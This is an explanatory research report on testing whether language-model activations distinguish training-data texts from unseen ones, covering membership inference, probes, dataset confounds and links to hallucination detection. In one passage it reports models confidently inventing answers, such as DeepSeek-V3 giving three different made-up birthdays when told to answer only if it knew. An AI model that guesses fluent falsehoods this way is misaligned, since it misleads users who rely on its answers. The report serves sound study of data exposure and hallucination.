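# Testing whether language models internally separate seen from unseen inputs, and what this says about hallucination

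## What is being measured, and why

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, its training data. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model's internals can save and study. Researchers have used activations to test whether a model represents inputs from its training data (seen inputs) differently from inputs that were not in that data (unseen inputs). In the standard experiment, they run a set of each kind through the model and save the activations. They then either train a small classifier to tell the sets apart or draw the activations as a scatter plot and look for two separate clusters.

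Privacy researchers have long worked on membership inference, deciding from a model's behaviour or internals whether a given text was in its training data. They call seen texts members and unseen texts non-members. Other researchers study hallucination, the tendency of models to produce fluent falsehoods. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected the two fields in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, reasoning that a model with no information about a query will often make something up.

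### From text to activations

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "Jordan" can depend on the "Michael" before it. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately and, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), does most of the feature extraction. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary, and it predicts the next token from those scores.

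Each of a layer's two parts computes an update and adds it to the vector it starts from, rather than overwriting that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation, or hidden state, is usually a snapshot of this total for one token at one layer. It contains from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a ten-token question yields about 1.3 million numbers. Researchers often keep only the vectors at the last token. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so only the last token's vectors can depend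 on the entire input. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space of the residual stream and adjusting the model's matrices to match would leave its behaviour exactly the same. Individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything, so researchers mostly look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates.

A probe tests whether a model's activations carry some piece of information. Researchers label each saved activation, for example as "seen" or "unseen", and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activation alone. The common linear version multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability. If the classifier predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, the information was present in the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warned against concluding much more.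 The probe is trained separately from the model, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Probe scores also need a baseline, because probes do surprisingly well even on the activations of networks with random weights.

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses many measurements into a few while keeping as much of their variation as it can. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate it with 88 fossil teeth, each with nine measurements. The teeth varied most in overall size, which accounted for 78.8% of the variation, and next in an aspect of shape, which accounted for 16.7%. A plot of these two variables kept over 95% of the variation and showed a compact group of teeth, thought to be one species, beside a looser group from some related animal. The procedure is the same for activations, but with thousands of measurements instead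 of nine. PCA doesn't use the "seen" and "unseen" labels. Researchers colour the dots by label afterwards, so a gap between the colours appears only if it lies along a direction of large variation.

### What counts as a hallucination

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, define hallucination in the ordinary way, as fluent text that is factually incorrect or unsupported by the available information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and note a common alternative that counts any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Under the alternative, a correct guess about something absent from the training data is a hallucination, and a falsehood copied from the training data is not. Part of the connection between hallucination and whether a model has seen an input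 would then be true by definition. Under the ordinary definition, experiments have to measure that connection.

Whether an answer is false also depends on the reference it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage. The paper proposes first specifying the reference and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Some hallucinations also have little obvious connection to what the model saw in training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The question contained everything needed for the right answer, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3.

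### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Loose talk about what a model "has seen" or "knows" covers at least four questions:

1. Was this exact text in the training data?
2. Does the model know the entity (the person, place or work) that the text is about?
3. Will its answer be correct?
4. Does the model act on any internal signal of these things?

Whether a text was in the training data is a fact about a collection of files, and someone with the files could check it without running the model. It doesn't tell us what the model retains of the text after training. For example, a model might process a web page containing an email address early in training. Halfway through, it can complete the address from the owner's name, but by the end it cannot, even though the text still counts as "seen". *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports this kind of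 forgetting for personal information, with models going through cycles of memorising and forgetting throughout training. In the Pythia family of open models, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces the forgetting of repeated passages to the influence of other training text that pulls the model in a different direction.

The distinction between seen and unseen text is also imprecise. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed passages that a model had memorised from the training data and trained new models without them. When the filter caught only overlaps of 50 tokens, the new models still completed 40 to 48% of the passages word for word. A stricter filter that caught overlaps of 5 tokens brought that below 2%. A passage can therefore be absent from the data while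 enough of its fragments remain to reconstruct it, so people who build test sets have to choose a cutoff by convention. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a text as unseen if fewer than 20% of its 13-token runs occur anywhere in the training corpus.

An entity is labelled known or unknown by whether the model can state facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues asked models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and dropped the cases in between. An unseen input can still be about famous entities. For example, quite possibly nobody had ever written the question of whether LeBron James was born before or after the film *12 Angry Men* came out. People confuse unseen inputs with unknown entities because the two often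 coincide. When Ferrando and colleagues tried 283 songs released after their models' training cutoff, the internal features they had found for unknown entities were more active on those titles.

A model can know an entity, and even have a particular fact stored, and still answer wrongly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may state this correctly when the question starts from Oasis but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. To measure how common such failures are, the researchers collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers are likely to train on. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, or a question placed in that passage. They counted it as known only if the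 model could also answer four differently worded questions, two in each direction. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25 to 33% of them without writing out intermediate reasoning. The measure is behavioural, since the researchers had no access to those models' training data. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors come mainly from missing text.

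Facts missing from the training data also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues analysed arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from patterns and must have learned individually. Their mathematical bound implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions after its first stage of training. The share that appears once indicates how much is missing, because if many birthdays appear only once, many others probably never appear, and the model has no basis for answering questions about those.

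A model can have an internal signal of ignorance without acting on it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They did not examine the model's activations in that example, so it may or may not have had an internal sign of ignorance, but its output did not reflect one. Other models sometimes decline to answer, as Gemma 2, an open model from Google, did when Ferrando and colleagues asked it about a nonexistent basketball player named Wilson Brown. Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing on how developers grade their models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. Under such training, a model could have a reliable internal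 signal of ignorance that has little effect on what it writes.

### Who wants the measurement

One group wants an early warning. A reading from the question alone, before the model has written a word, could stop a bad answer or send the model to look the matter up first, and Ji and colleagues suggested both uses. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) makes the target precise. For a prompt x, the risk is the total probability of all the wrong answers the model might give:

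p\*(x) = Σ p(a | x) · 1[a is incorrect]

The sum runs over possible answers a, and the last term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model that would answer correctly seven times in ten has a risk of 0.3, and the probe estimates that figure from the prompt's activations. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) pursues a variant that would check the risk at every token while the model writes. The probe's running time was small compared with the roughly 4.3 seconds that generation took, so it is not much of an obstacle.

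Other people care about exposure for its own sake. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their copyrighted work, and private individuals may want to know the same about their personal information. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites leaked test sets and private data as reasons for its work, and *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) cites contamination and copyright. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer its contents from the model.

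Most methods for telling seen from unseen text use the probabilities a model assigns to the text's tokens, since a model should find text from its own training data easier to predict. These methods work poorly once the seen and unseen sets are well matched. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a random seen text ranks above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods, and the best averaged 0.68. Zhang and colleagues studied post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model to follow instructions. On a model they had trained on over 2.5 million examples, the best method averaged 0.558. These weak results are one reason to examine the model's internal activations. Liu and colleagues assume that seen texts produce different activations from unseen ones, and train a linear probe to detect the difference.

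### From two clouds to a warning

Getting from a plot with two clouds to the claim that a model can sense its own coming hallucinations takes four steps:

1. The activations for seen and unseen inputs separate.
2. The separation reflects exposure, meaning that it exists because the model trained on one set and not on the other.
3. Exposure predicts errors.
4. The model uses the signal when it decides what to write.

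Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. News stories from 2020 and 2024 differ in their names and topics, so a probe could separate them even in a model trained on neither. Even if a probe could detect exposure perfectly, exposure could still be a poor guide to errors, because models fail to recall many of the facts they store. And a signal that predicts errors may have no influence on the output, which is Belinkov's objection to reading too much into probes.

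How much of the chain researchers need to establish depends on the purpose. A publisher checking whether a model was trained on its books only needs to know that the separation reflects exposure. A company that wants an alarm on its chatbot needs a reading that predicts errors, but the model itself doesn't have to use that signal, because the alarm can be outside the model. The company could even ignore exposure and train the probe directly on right and wrong answers. The claim that a model recognises its own ignorance and holds back because of it does depend on the model using the signal. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

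## Choosing the seen and unseen inputs

A probe will use any difference between the two sets of texts, not only whether the model trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. If someone added "The quick, brown fox jumps" to the start of every seen text and to none of the unseen ones, a program could sort the texts almost perfectly by looking for the phrase, without consulting the model. Exchangeable sets are the opposite extreme, because nobody could tell them apart from the text alone. A detector that gets no information from the model can't do better than 50% on such sets, so any result above that has to come from the effects of training on the model.

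Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, put this in the language of medical trials, with inclusion in the training data as the treatment. Write A = 1 for a seen text and A = 0 for an unseen one, and let Y be the score a detector gives it. Each text also has two hypothetical scores, Y(1) if the model had trained on it and Y(0) if it hadn't. The average gap between the sets is then the sum of two parts:

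E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1] + {E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0]}

The first part is the effect of exposure. The part in braces is the gap the two sets would show even without exposure, because of their dates, topics or formatting. An experiment on existing texts measures only the total. If chance alone decided which texts went into training, this gap is zero on average. Otherwise, estimating its size requires further evidence. A trained probe is especially likely to pick up the gap, because fitting searches thousands of activation coordinates for whatever separates the labels.

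Researchers have six main ways to build the sets, and the most convenient ones give the least control over that unwanted gap.

### Text from before and after the cutoff

The easiest design is a temporal split, in which text from before the model's training cutoff counts as seen and later text as unseen. It requires little more than downloading text, and it works for any model with a published cutoff, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. Ji and colleagues used it to compare BBC news stories from 2020 and 2024. However, the labels are uncertain. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that a developer may have collected a source long before the official cutoff, in which case the model never saw articles the source published between collection and the cutoff. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its training data may include some text from after the official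 date.

A more serious problem is that writing changes over time. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, consists of snippets from Wikipedia pages about events, with seen pages from before 2017 and unseen pages from 2023 onwards. Such snippets often mention dates. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well a text-only baseline, a classifier that never queries the model, could do on WikiMIA and seven other published sets. They tried three simple methods:

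- Date detection extracts every date in a text and labels the text as seen if all of them fall before some threshold.
- A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in each text and ignores their order. They trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest.
- Rare-word selection finds words and short phrases that occur far more often in seen texts than in unseen ones. It labels a new text as seen if it contains any of them.

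On every set, one of these methods beat the best published attack that did use a model. In the table, "caught at 5%" is the share of seen texts a method identifies when it wrongly flags 5% of the unseen ones, so random guessing would catch 5%.

| Evaluation set | Seen / unseen texts | Measure | Best attack using the model | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages before 2017 / from 2023 | Caught at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
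| BookMIA | Books GPT-3 had memorised / books first published from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia before March 2020 / from August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Scientific papers before July 2020 / from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | All papers before March 2023 / March 2023 | Caught at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | February 2023 / March 2023 | Caught at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
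| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions translated into English | Caught at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books digitised before / after February 2019 | Caught at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, date detection alone caught 52.3% of the seen texts, more than the best attack did. Some of the other margins, such as the 0.003 difference in AUC on Temporal Wiki, are too small to show that counting words is the better method. Even so, if word counts do about as well as an attack with access to the model, the attack's score is no evidence that the model remembers anything. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test portions of BookMIA, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.803. That is still far above chance, so the classifier was not just recognising authors or their characters.

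These baselines show that an attack could be using the date, and *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that Min-K% Prob was. This attack scores a text by the probability the model assigns to its least likely tokens. On WikiMIA, it had an AUC of about 0.7 with the Pythia models. Maini, Jia and colleagues then replaced the seen articles with older Wikipedia articles that the developers had held back from training. The models had trained on neither set, so a test that detected exposure should have had an AUC of 0.5, but the AUC was still about 0.7. When the seen and unseen articles came from the same period, it was close to 0.5.

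Narrowing the time gap between seen and unseen papers helps, but some differences in wording remain. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than February papers to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on 14 March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term tied to a conference with a deadline that month. These differences are weak clues, since the text-only method caught only 2.7% of seen papers where guessing would catch 1%. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same two months with their own bag-of-words classifier and got an AUC of 0.534, compared with 0.69 on papers from a wider span of dates. A narrow window is therefore the best version of a temporal split, but it needs a source that publishes a great deal every month and a cutoff date that is right for that source.

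### Text from a different source

Researchers can also take unseen texts from a collection the developer didn't use and try to make them resemble the seen ones by filtering and rewriting them. This requires knowing what the developer did use, and the filtering and rewriting tend to introduce new differences between the two sets.

LAION-MI was a careful attempt to build a set of unseen captions comparable to those in LAION, a public collection of images and captions. Its creators took captions in other languages from a sister collection, applied LAION's image-quality filter and translated the captions into English. They then selected a subset that a classifier found hard to separate from the seen captions, and a PCA plot appeared to confirm the match. The two sets matched on average, but Das and colleagues found that some seen captions contained characters the translation software never produced.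 A non-breaking space, for instance, appeared in 0.30% of the seen captions and in none of the unseen ones. Using many such rare clues, they correctly identified 8.9% of seen captions while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones.

The Gutenberg set has a similar flaw. Both halves contain books originally published between 1850 and 1910, but volunteers added the unseen ones to the Project Gutenberg website later, after the site had changed the links in its standard preface from ".htm" to ".html". Das and colleagues still identified 16.6% of seen books at a 1% false positive rate using only the books' own text. Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of every book and still got an AUC of 0.89, partly because of old spellings such as "mediæval".

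### A held-out part of the same corpus

Some developers set aside a random portion of their data before training. The Pile, a large public text collection, has an official test portion, and the Pythia models were trained on the rest. This split is free to use, and because it is random, the two portions should not differ systematically in date or format. On seven parts of the Pile, Meeus and colleagues' text-only classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55, about what guessing would score. However, few developers publish such a split, and the Pile is too small for training a state-of-the-art model. Das and colleagues recommend the newer DataComp-LM, whose creators trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on random samples from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Most of those models were trained only on filtered samples, so researchers would have to apply the same filter to the unseen texts.

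Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on the Pile split, against Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No type of text except GitHub code gave an AUC above 0.6. The strongest attack compares the model's predictions with those of a reference model. With the largest Pythia model, its AUC on Wikipedia articles was 0.579 when the seen and unseen articles came from the same period, but 0.796 when the unseen ones came from 2023.

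Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results. The first is that developers train models on most texts only about once. The attacks improved steadily on models that had gone through the same data several times. The second reason is that seen and unseen texts overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia article also appeared somewhere in the training data, compared with 76.9% for GitHub code.

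Removing the unseen texts with the most overlap brings back the problem that the random split was meant to solve, because the texts that remain are unusual. When Duan and colleagues kept only unseen texts with at most 20% overlap, one attack's AUC on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But Meeus and colleagues' text-only classifier separated the remaining texts from the seen papers with an AUC of 0.783, and it reached 0.86 on GitHub code.

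Even ordinary removal of duplicates can create a difference between seen and unseen text. Wang and colleagues imagine two nearly identical documents. The developer deletes one if both land in the training portion, but keeps both if they land in the test portion and the developer compares test documents only with training documents. Near-duplicate pairs then become a sign of unseen text. Removing duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it avoids the problem, but nobody can do this after the model has been trained.

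An attack can also miss a text that is almost entirely copied from the training data. Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in seen texts and set the reference-model attack to flag 10% of truly unseen texts as seen. It flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts. Conversely, Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that if a developer deleted every line of the Harry Potter books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an invented one, "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia pages mention it. Researchers studying copying therefore need to check for overlap in wording, while those studying what a model knows about an entity need to search the data for its name.

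Training can leave a detectable trace even when results on single texts are near chance. Maini and colleagues combined 52 scores, compared groups of 1,000 texts, and could distinguish the training and validation portions in all 20 parts of the Pile. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues agree that most apparent successes came from shortcuts in badly designed datasets, but argue that membership inference attacks can still work on language models.

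### Newly written items

When there is no held-out portion, people can write new texts to match old ones. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, to check whether models had memorised GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed a check by a second solver and a quality audit, and the researchers dropped another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

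They then tested the match in three ways. Nineteen people tried to spot the new problem in groups of four old problems and one new one. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, which is not clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Finally, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

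More recent models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, though many of the strongest showed little or no drop. The researchers caution that the two sets are very similar but not identically distributed. Asking people to tell the sets apart is also a weaker test than using a classifier, which can compare word frequencies across hundreds of problems at once.

This approach suits short items and takes a lot of human labour. The problems also can't be assumed to stay unseen. The researchers had to send them to AI companies to test their models, and had promised to publish the set by June 2025. Scale AI's *gsm1k* is now public on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, so a newer model may well have trained on it. The "seen" label is uncertain too, because outsiders usually can't confirm that a developer trained on GSM8K.

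### Random assignment before training

Ideally, a developer would train the model many times, flipping a coin each time to decide whether to include a particular text. This is too expensive for a large model, so the usual compromise is to train once and flip a separate coin for each of many texts. Including one text can slightly change the model's score on another, but Even and colleagues prove that the estimate remains reliable if no single text has much influence on the trained model.

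Wang and colleagues found a way to get random assignment from some existing models. Developers shuffle the data before training, so whether a text comes early or late is random. For a copy of the model saved partway through training, the texts before that point are seen and the later ones are unseen. They did this for Pythia at step 97,000 of 143,000, just before the end of its first pass through the data. Four kinds of text-only classifier, the most sophisticated of which used embeddings from the language model BERT, scored between 0.490 and 0.505. So did most of the published attacks, and none was significantly above chance on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The method requires public training data, saved intermediate models and the exact order of the texts, which rules out models such as Llama and Qwen. Researchers should also sample from the whole period before the checkpoint,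 because Duan and colleagues found that recently seen texts are noticeably easier to detect.

A developer or data owner can instead plant artificial texts in the training data. The developers of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, inserted unusual machine-written sequences 10, 100 or 1,000 times each. The program that wrote them can generate more that the model never saw. Meeus and colleagues found that the best attack reached an AUC of 0.70 on sequences repeated 1,000 times, while a version of Liu and colleagues' linear probe scored only 0.48 on them. Because the sequences are deliberately strange, these results may not carry over to ordinary prose.

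Planted text also gives a firm limit on false alarms. Zhang, Das and colleagues suppose that a publisher picks a random string from a set X of candidates and hides it in an article. Later, someone ranks all the candidates by how familiar they appear to the model. If the model never trained on the string, and its appearance online didn't affect any other training text, then

P(the string ranks in the top k) ≤ k / |X|

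With 1,000 candidates, the chance of a false alarm from a top-ten ranking is at most 1%. The publisher has to plan this before the developer collects the data.

### Invented entities taught by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small dataset, lets researchers choose what a model sees without having to train it from scratch. They can invent people or aliases that appear nowhere else, put a random half of them in the fine-tuning texts and hold out the rest. This works with any open model. Because the researchers write the texts, they can also repeat a name without giving any facts about it, which separates exposure to the name from knowledge about the person. An invented name may resemble a real one, but random assignment spreads these resemblances evenly across both halves.

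Even and colleagues used a similar design with real texts, and their results show how large the unwanted gap can be. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on half of a collection of titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. An attack based on the model's prediction errors had an AUC of about 0.6 when the unseen texts were the other half of the collection, and above 0.95 when they were titles from the second Trump administration. The careless choice of unseen texts made a modest effect of exposure look like almost perfect separation.

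This control makes the test less realistic. A model may see a small fine-tuning set several times, whereas it sees most of its original training text about once. Meeus and colleagues consider it an open question how well results from fine-tuned models apply to larger models and datasets.

### Whether matching is enough

Matching the seen and unseen sets of a temporal split on average length, topics or even sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) may not be enough. LAION-MI and Gutenberg suggest this, as their creators matched the sets on image quality or publication date but missed other clues. Shi and colleagues identify a weakness of matching by meaning, because most attacks respond to exact wording and two sets can cover the same subjects in different words.

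For their own benchmark, they matched quality scores and dates where they could, and gave each pair of sets equal numbers of texts and nearly equal numbers of tokens. An optimisation program then searched the training data for seen texts whose word frequencies were as close as possible to those of the unseen ones. After this matching, a bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52, close to chance, in each of nine domains. They dropped two other domains because no unseen text passed the overlap filter. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the sets, the attacks' AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. So matching can work, but it has to cover wording as well as meaning, and their method needed access to the full training data.

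Even and colleagues offer a statistical correction for sets that differ somewhat. They train a text-only classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a text x belongs to the seen set. Each unseen text then gets the weight

π(x) / (1 − π(x))

so unseen texts that look like seen ones count for more. In the White House experiment, this brought the inflated AUC of over 0.95 back to about 0.6. The correction fails where the sets hardly overlap. If every text that mentions 2023 is unseen and every text that looks old is seen, there are no comparable texts to give more weight to. WikiMIA, with a text-only AUC of 0.99 in Meeus and colleagues' test, is close to that situation. Their mathematical guarantees also apply mainly to scores based on the model's prediction errors, so anyone using the correction with a trained probe would need to validate it separately.

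### Start with the text-only baseline

A text-only test is cheap, and it can save the whole cost of extracting activations. A sensible order of work is:

1. Decide what "unseen" means for the question at hand, and record how much overlap with the training data is acceptable. Remove duplicates before splitting the texts, if that is still possible.
2. Train several text-only classifiers on part of the data and test them on the rest. Include date detection, word counts, rare phrases and embeddings from an unrelated model. Repeat with different random splits, since Maini and colleagues saw one attack's AUC swing between 0.4 and 0.7 from one sample of the Pile to another.
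3. Check the share of seen texts caught at 1% false alarms as well as the AUC, because sets that match on average can still differ in their unusual texts.
4. If any classifier clearly beats chance, stop and rebuild the sets. With 1,000 test texts on each side, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.013. A score of 0.51 is then unremarkable, but 0.60 is a failure.
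5. If the sets pass, fit the probe, and fit the same kind of probe to a model that trained on neither set. Activations contain far more information about a text than word counts do, so a probe may find differences that every simple baseline missed. If it separates the sets equally well in both models, the separation is not evidence of exposure.

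## Extracting activations and training a probe

One pass of an input through a model produces a vector for every token at every layer. Researchers must decide which vectors to keep, how to fit a probe to them and how to check that the result isn't due to chance. A poor choice in any of these can produce a separation unrelated to whether the model has seen the inputs before.

### Which token, prompt and layer

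Most experiments keep one vector per input at each layer, and there are three usual places to get it:

- The last token of an entity's name. By this point, attention can have combined "Michael" with "Jordan", and the words after the name can't affect the vector. This works well for comparing known and unknown entities, but many texts aren't about a single entity.
- The last token of the whole input. This vector can depend on everything before it. It also depends on the last token itself, so if the seen texts end in full stops and the unseen ones break off mid-sentence, a probe can sort them by punctuation.
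- The average over all tokens. Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, used this average at every layer. It can include traces of a memorised phrase from the middle of a text, but mixes them with everything around the phrase. It is also somewhat like a word count, so it preserves differences in topic.

A newer option is to learn which tokens matter. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes attention probes, which calculate a score from a matrix A with one row per token:

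score = softmax(Aθ₁)ᵀ Aθ₂

The vector θ₁ sets the weight of each token, and θ₂ classifies the input. Together they have twice as many parameters as a plain linear probe.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues wrapped each text in a prompt that asked whether the text was correct. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used no prompt, arguing that one simplifies the problem. A fixed prompt makes every input end in the same token, which removes the punctuation problem. But a question about correctness probably changes what the model computes at that token, and the activations may then reflect whether the model judges the text to be true instead of whether it has seen the text before. It is safer to use the same neutral prompt for seen and unseen texts.

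A middle layer is a reasonable default for the probe. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a mixture of factual and hallucinated answers, and trained probes to tell the two apart. The average AUC was 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer, which was layer 14, 16 or 18 depending on the model. These probes detected falsehood, so the best layer for detecting exposure could be different.

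### Read before any answer tokens

When the inputs are questions with answers, researchers can read the activations before or after the model processes the answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, considers both options. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) argues that only reading them before the answer is acceptable for detecting exposure.

Training on a question tends to make a model better at answering it. A vector computed after the answer contains information about how well that answer fits the model's predictions, and so about whether the model would have got the question right. If the seen questions happen to be slightly easier, a probe could separate them from the unseen ones by difficulty, even in a model that trained on neither set.

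Matching seen and unseen questions on difficulty doesn't stop a probe from separating them by how well the model performs. The model will still do better on the questions it trained on. The researchers already know this from its test scores, so a probe that detects only the better performance gives them no independent evidence of what caused it.

Reading activations earlier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because those at the end of a question already predict whether the answer will be right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. With one version of the open model Mistral, the AUC was 0.85 at the tokens containing the answer, such as "Hartford" for the capital of Connecticut, and 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado,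 Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found a similar early signal in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their trivia-trained probes also worked on other sets of factual questions. Researchers who read early therefore still need sets of equal difficulty. Braun suggests also reading after the answer as a check, because a much larger separation there is a sign that the later probe detected competence.

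The rule applies only to measuring exposure. A hallucination alarm needs a signal of competence, and if it can run after the answer is finished, the answer tokens are the better place to read activations.

### Fitting the probe

Coordinates of an activation can differ greatly in scale, so researchers usually standardise them first. For coordinate j,

x̃ⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

where mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over the training items only. Including the test items would let information about them leak into the fit. The same applies to any other step that learns from data, such as compressing the activations with PCA.

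Logistic regression then computes z = w·x̃ + b for each item and converts it into a probability of being seen, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With y = 1 for seen items and y = 0 for unseen ones, fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ [log(1 + e^zᵢ) − yᵢzᵢ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum penalises wrong predictions, especially confident ones. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual items. Researchers choose its strength, λ, on validation data. For example, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tries five values from 0.01 to 100.

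Ridge regression replaces the labels with ỹ = +1 and ỹ = −1 and minimises the squared error plus a similar penalty:

Σ (ỹᵢ − w·x̃ᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

A ridge regression probe has an exact solution, w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀỹ, where X is the matrix of standardised activations, ỹ is the vector of labels and λ sets the regularisation strength. The simplest probe requires no fitting and uses the difference-of-means axis, w = (average activation on seen inputs) − (average activation on unseen inputs).

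The penalty can matter more than the type of probe. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the average AUC was 0.834 for the difference-of-means axis, 0.928 for logistic regression without a penalty, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty. Replacing the strongly penalized regression with a small neural network changed the AUC by at most 0.002.

All questions about an entity should go into the same portion of the data, either training or test, so that the test items are new to the probe. If ten questions labeled "seen" mention LeBron James and eight of them are in the training portion, the probe can learn to associate his name with that label and get the other two right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly keeps all activations from one chain of reasoning in the same portion because they are strongly correlated.

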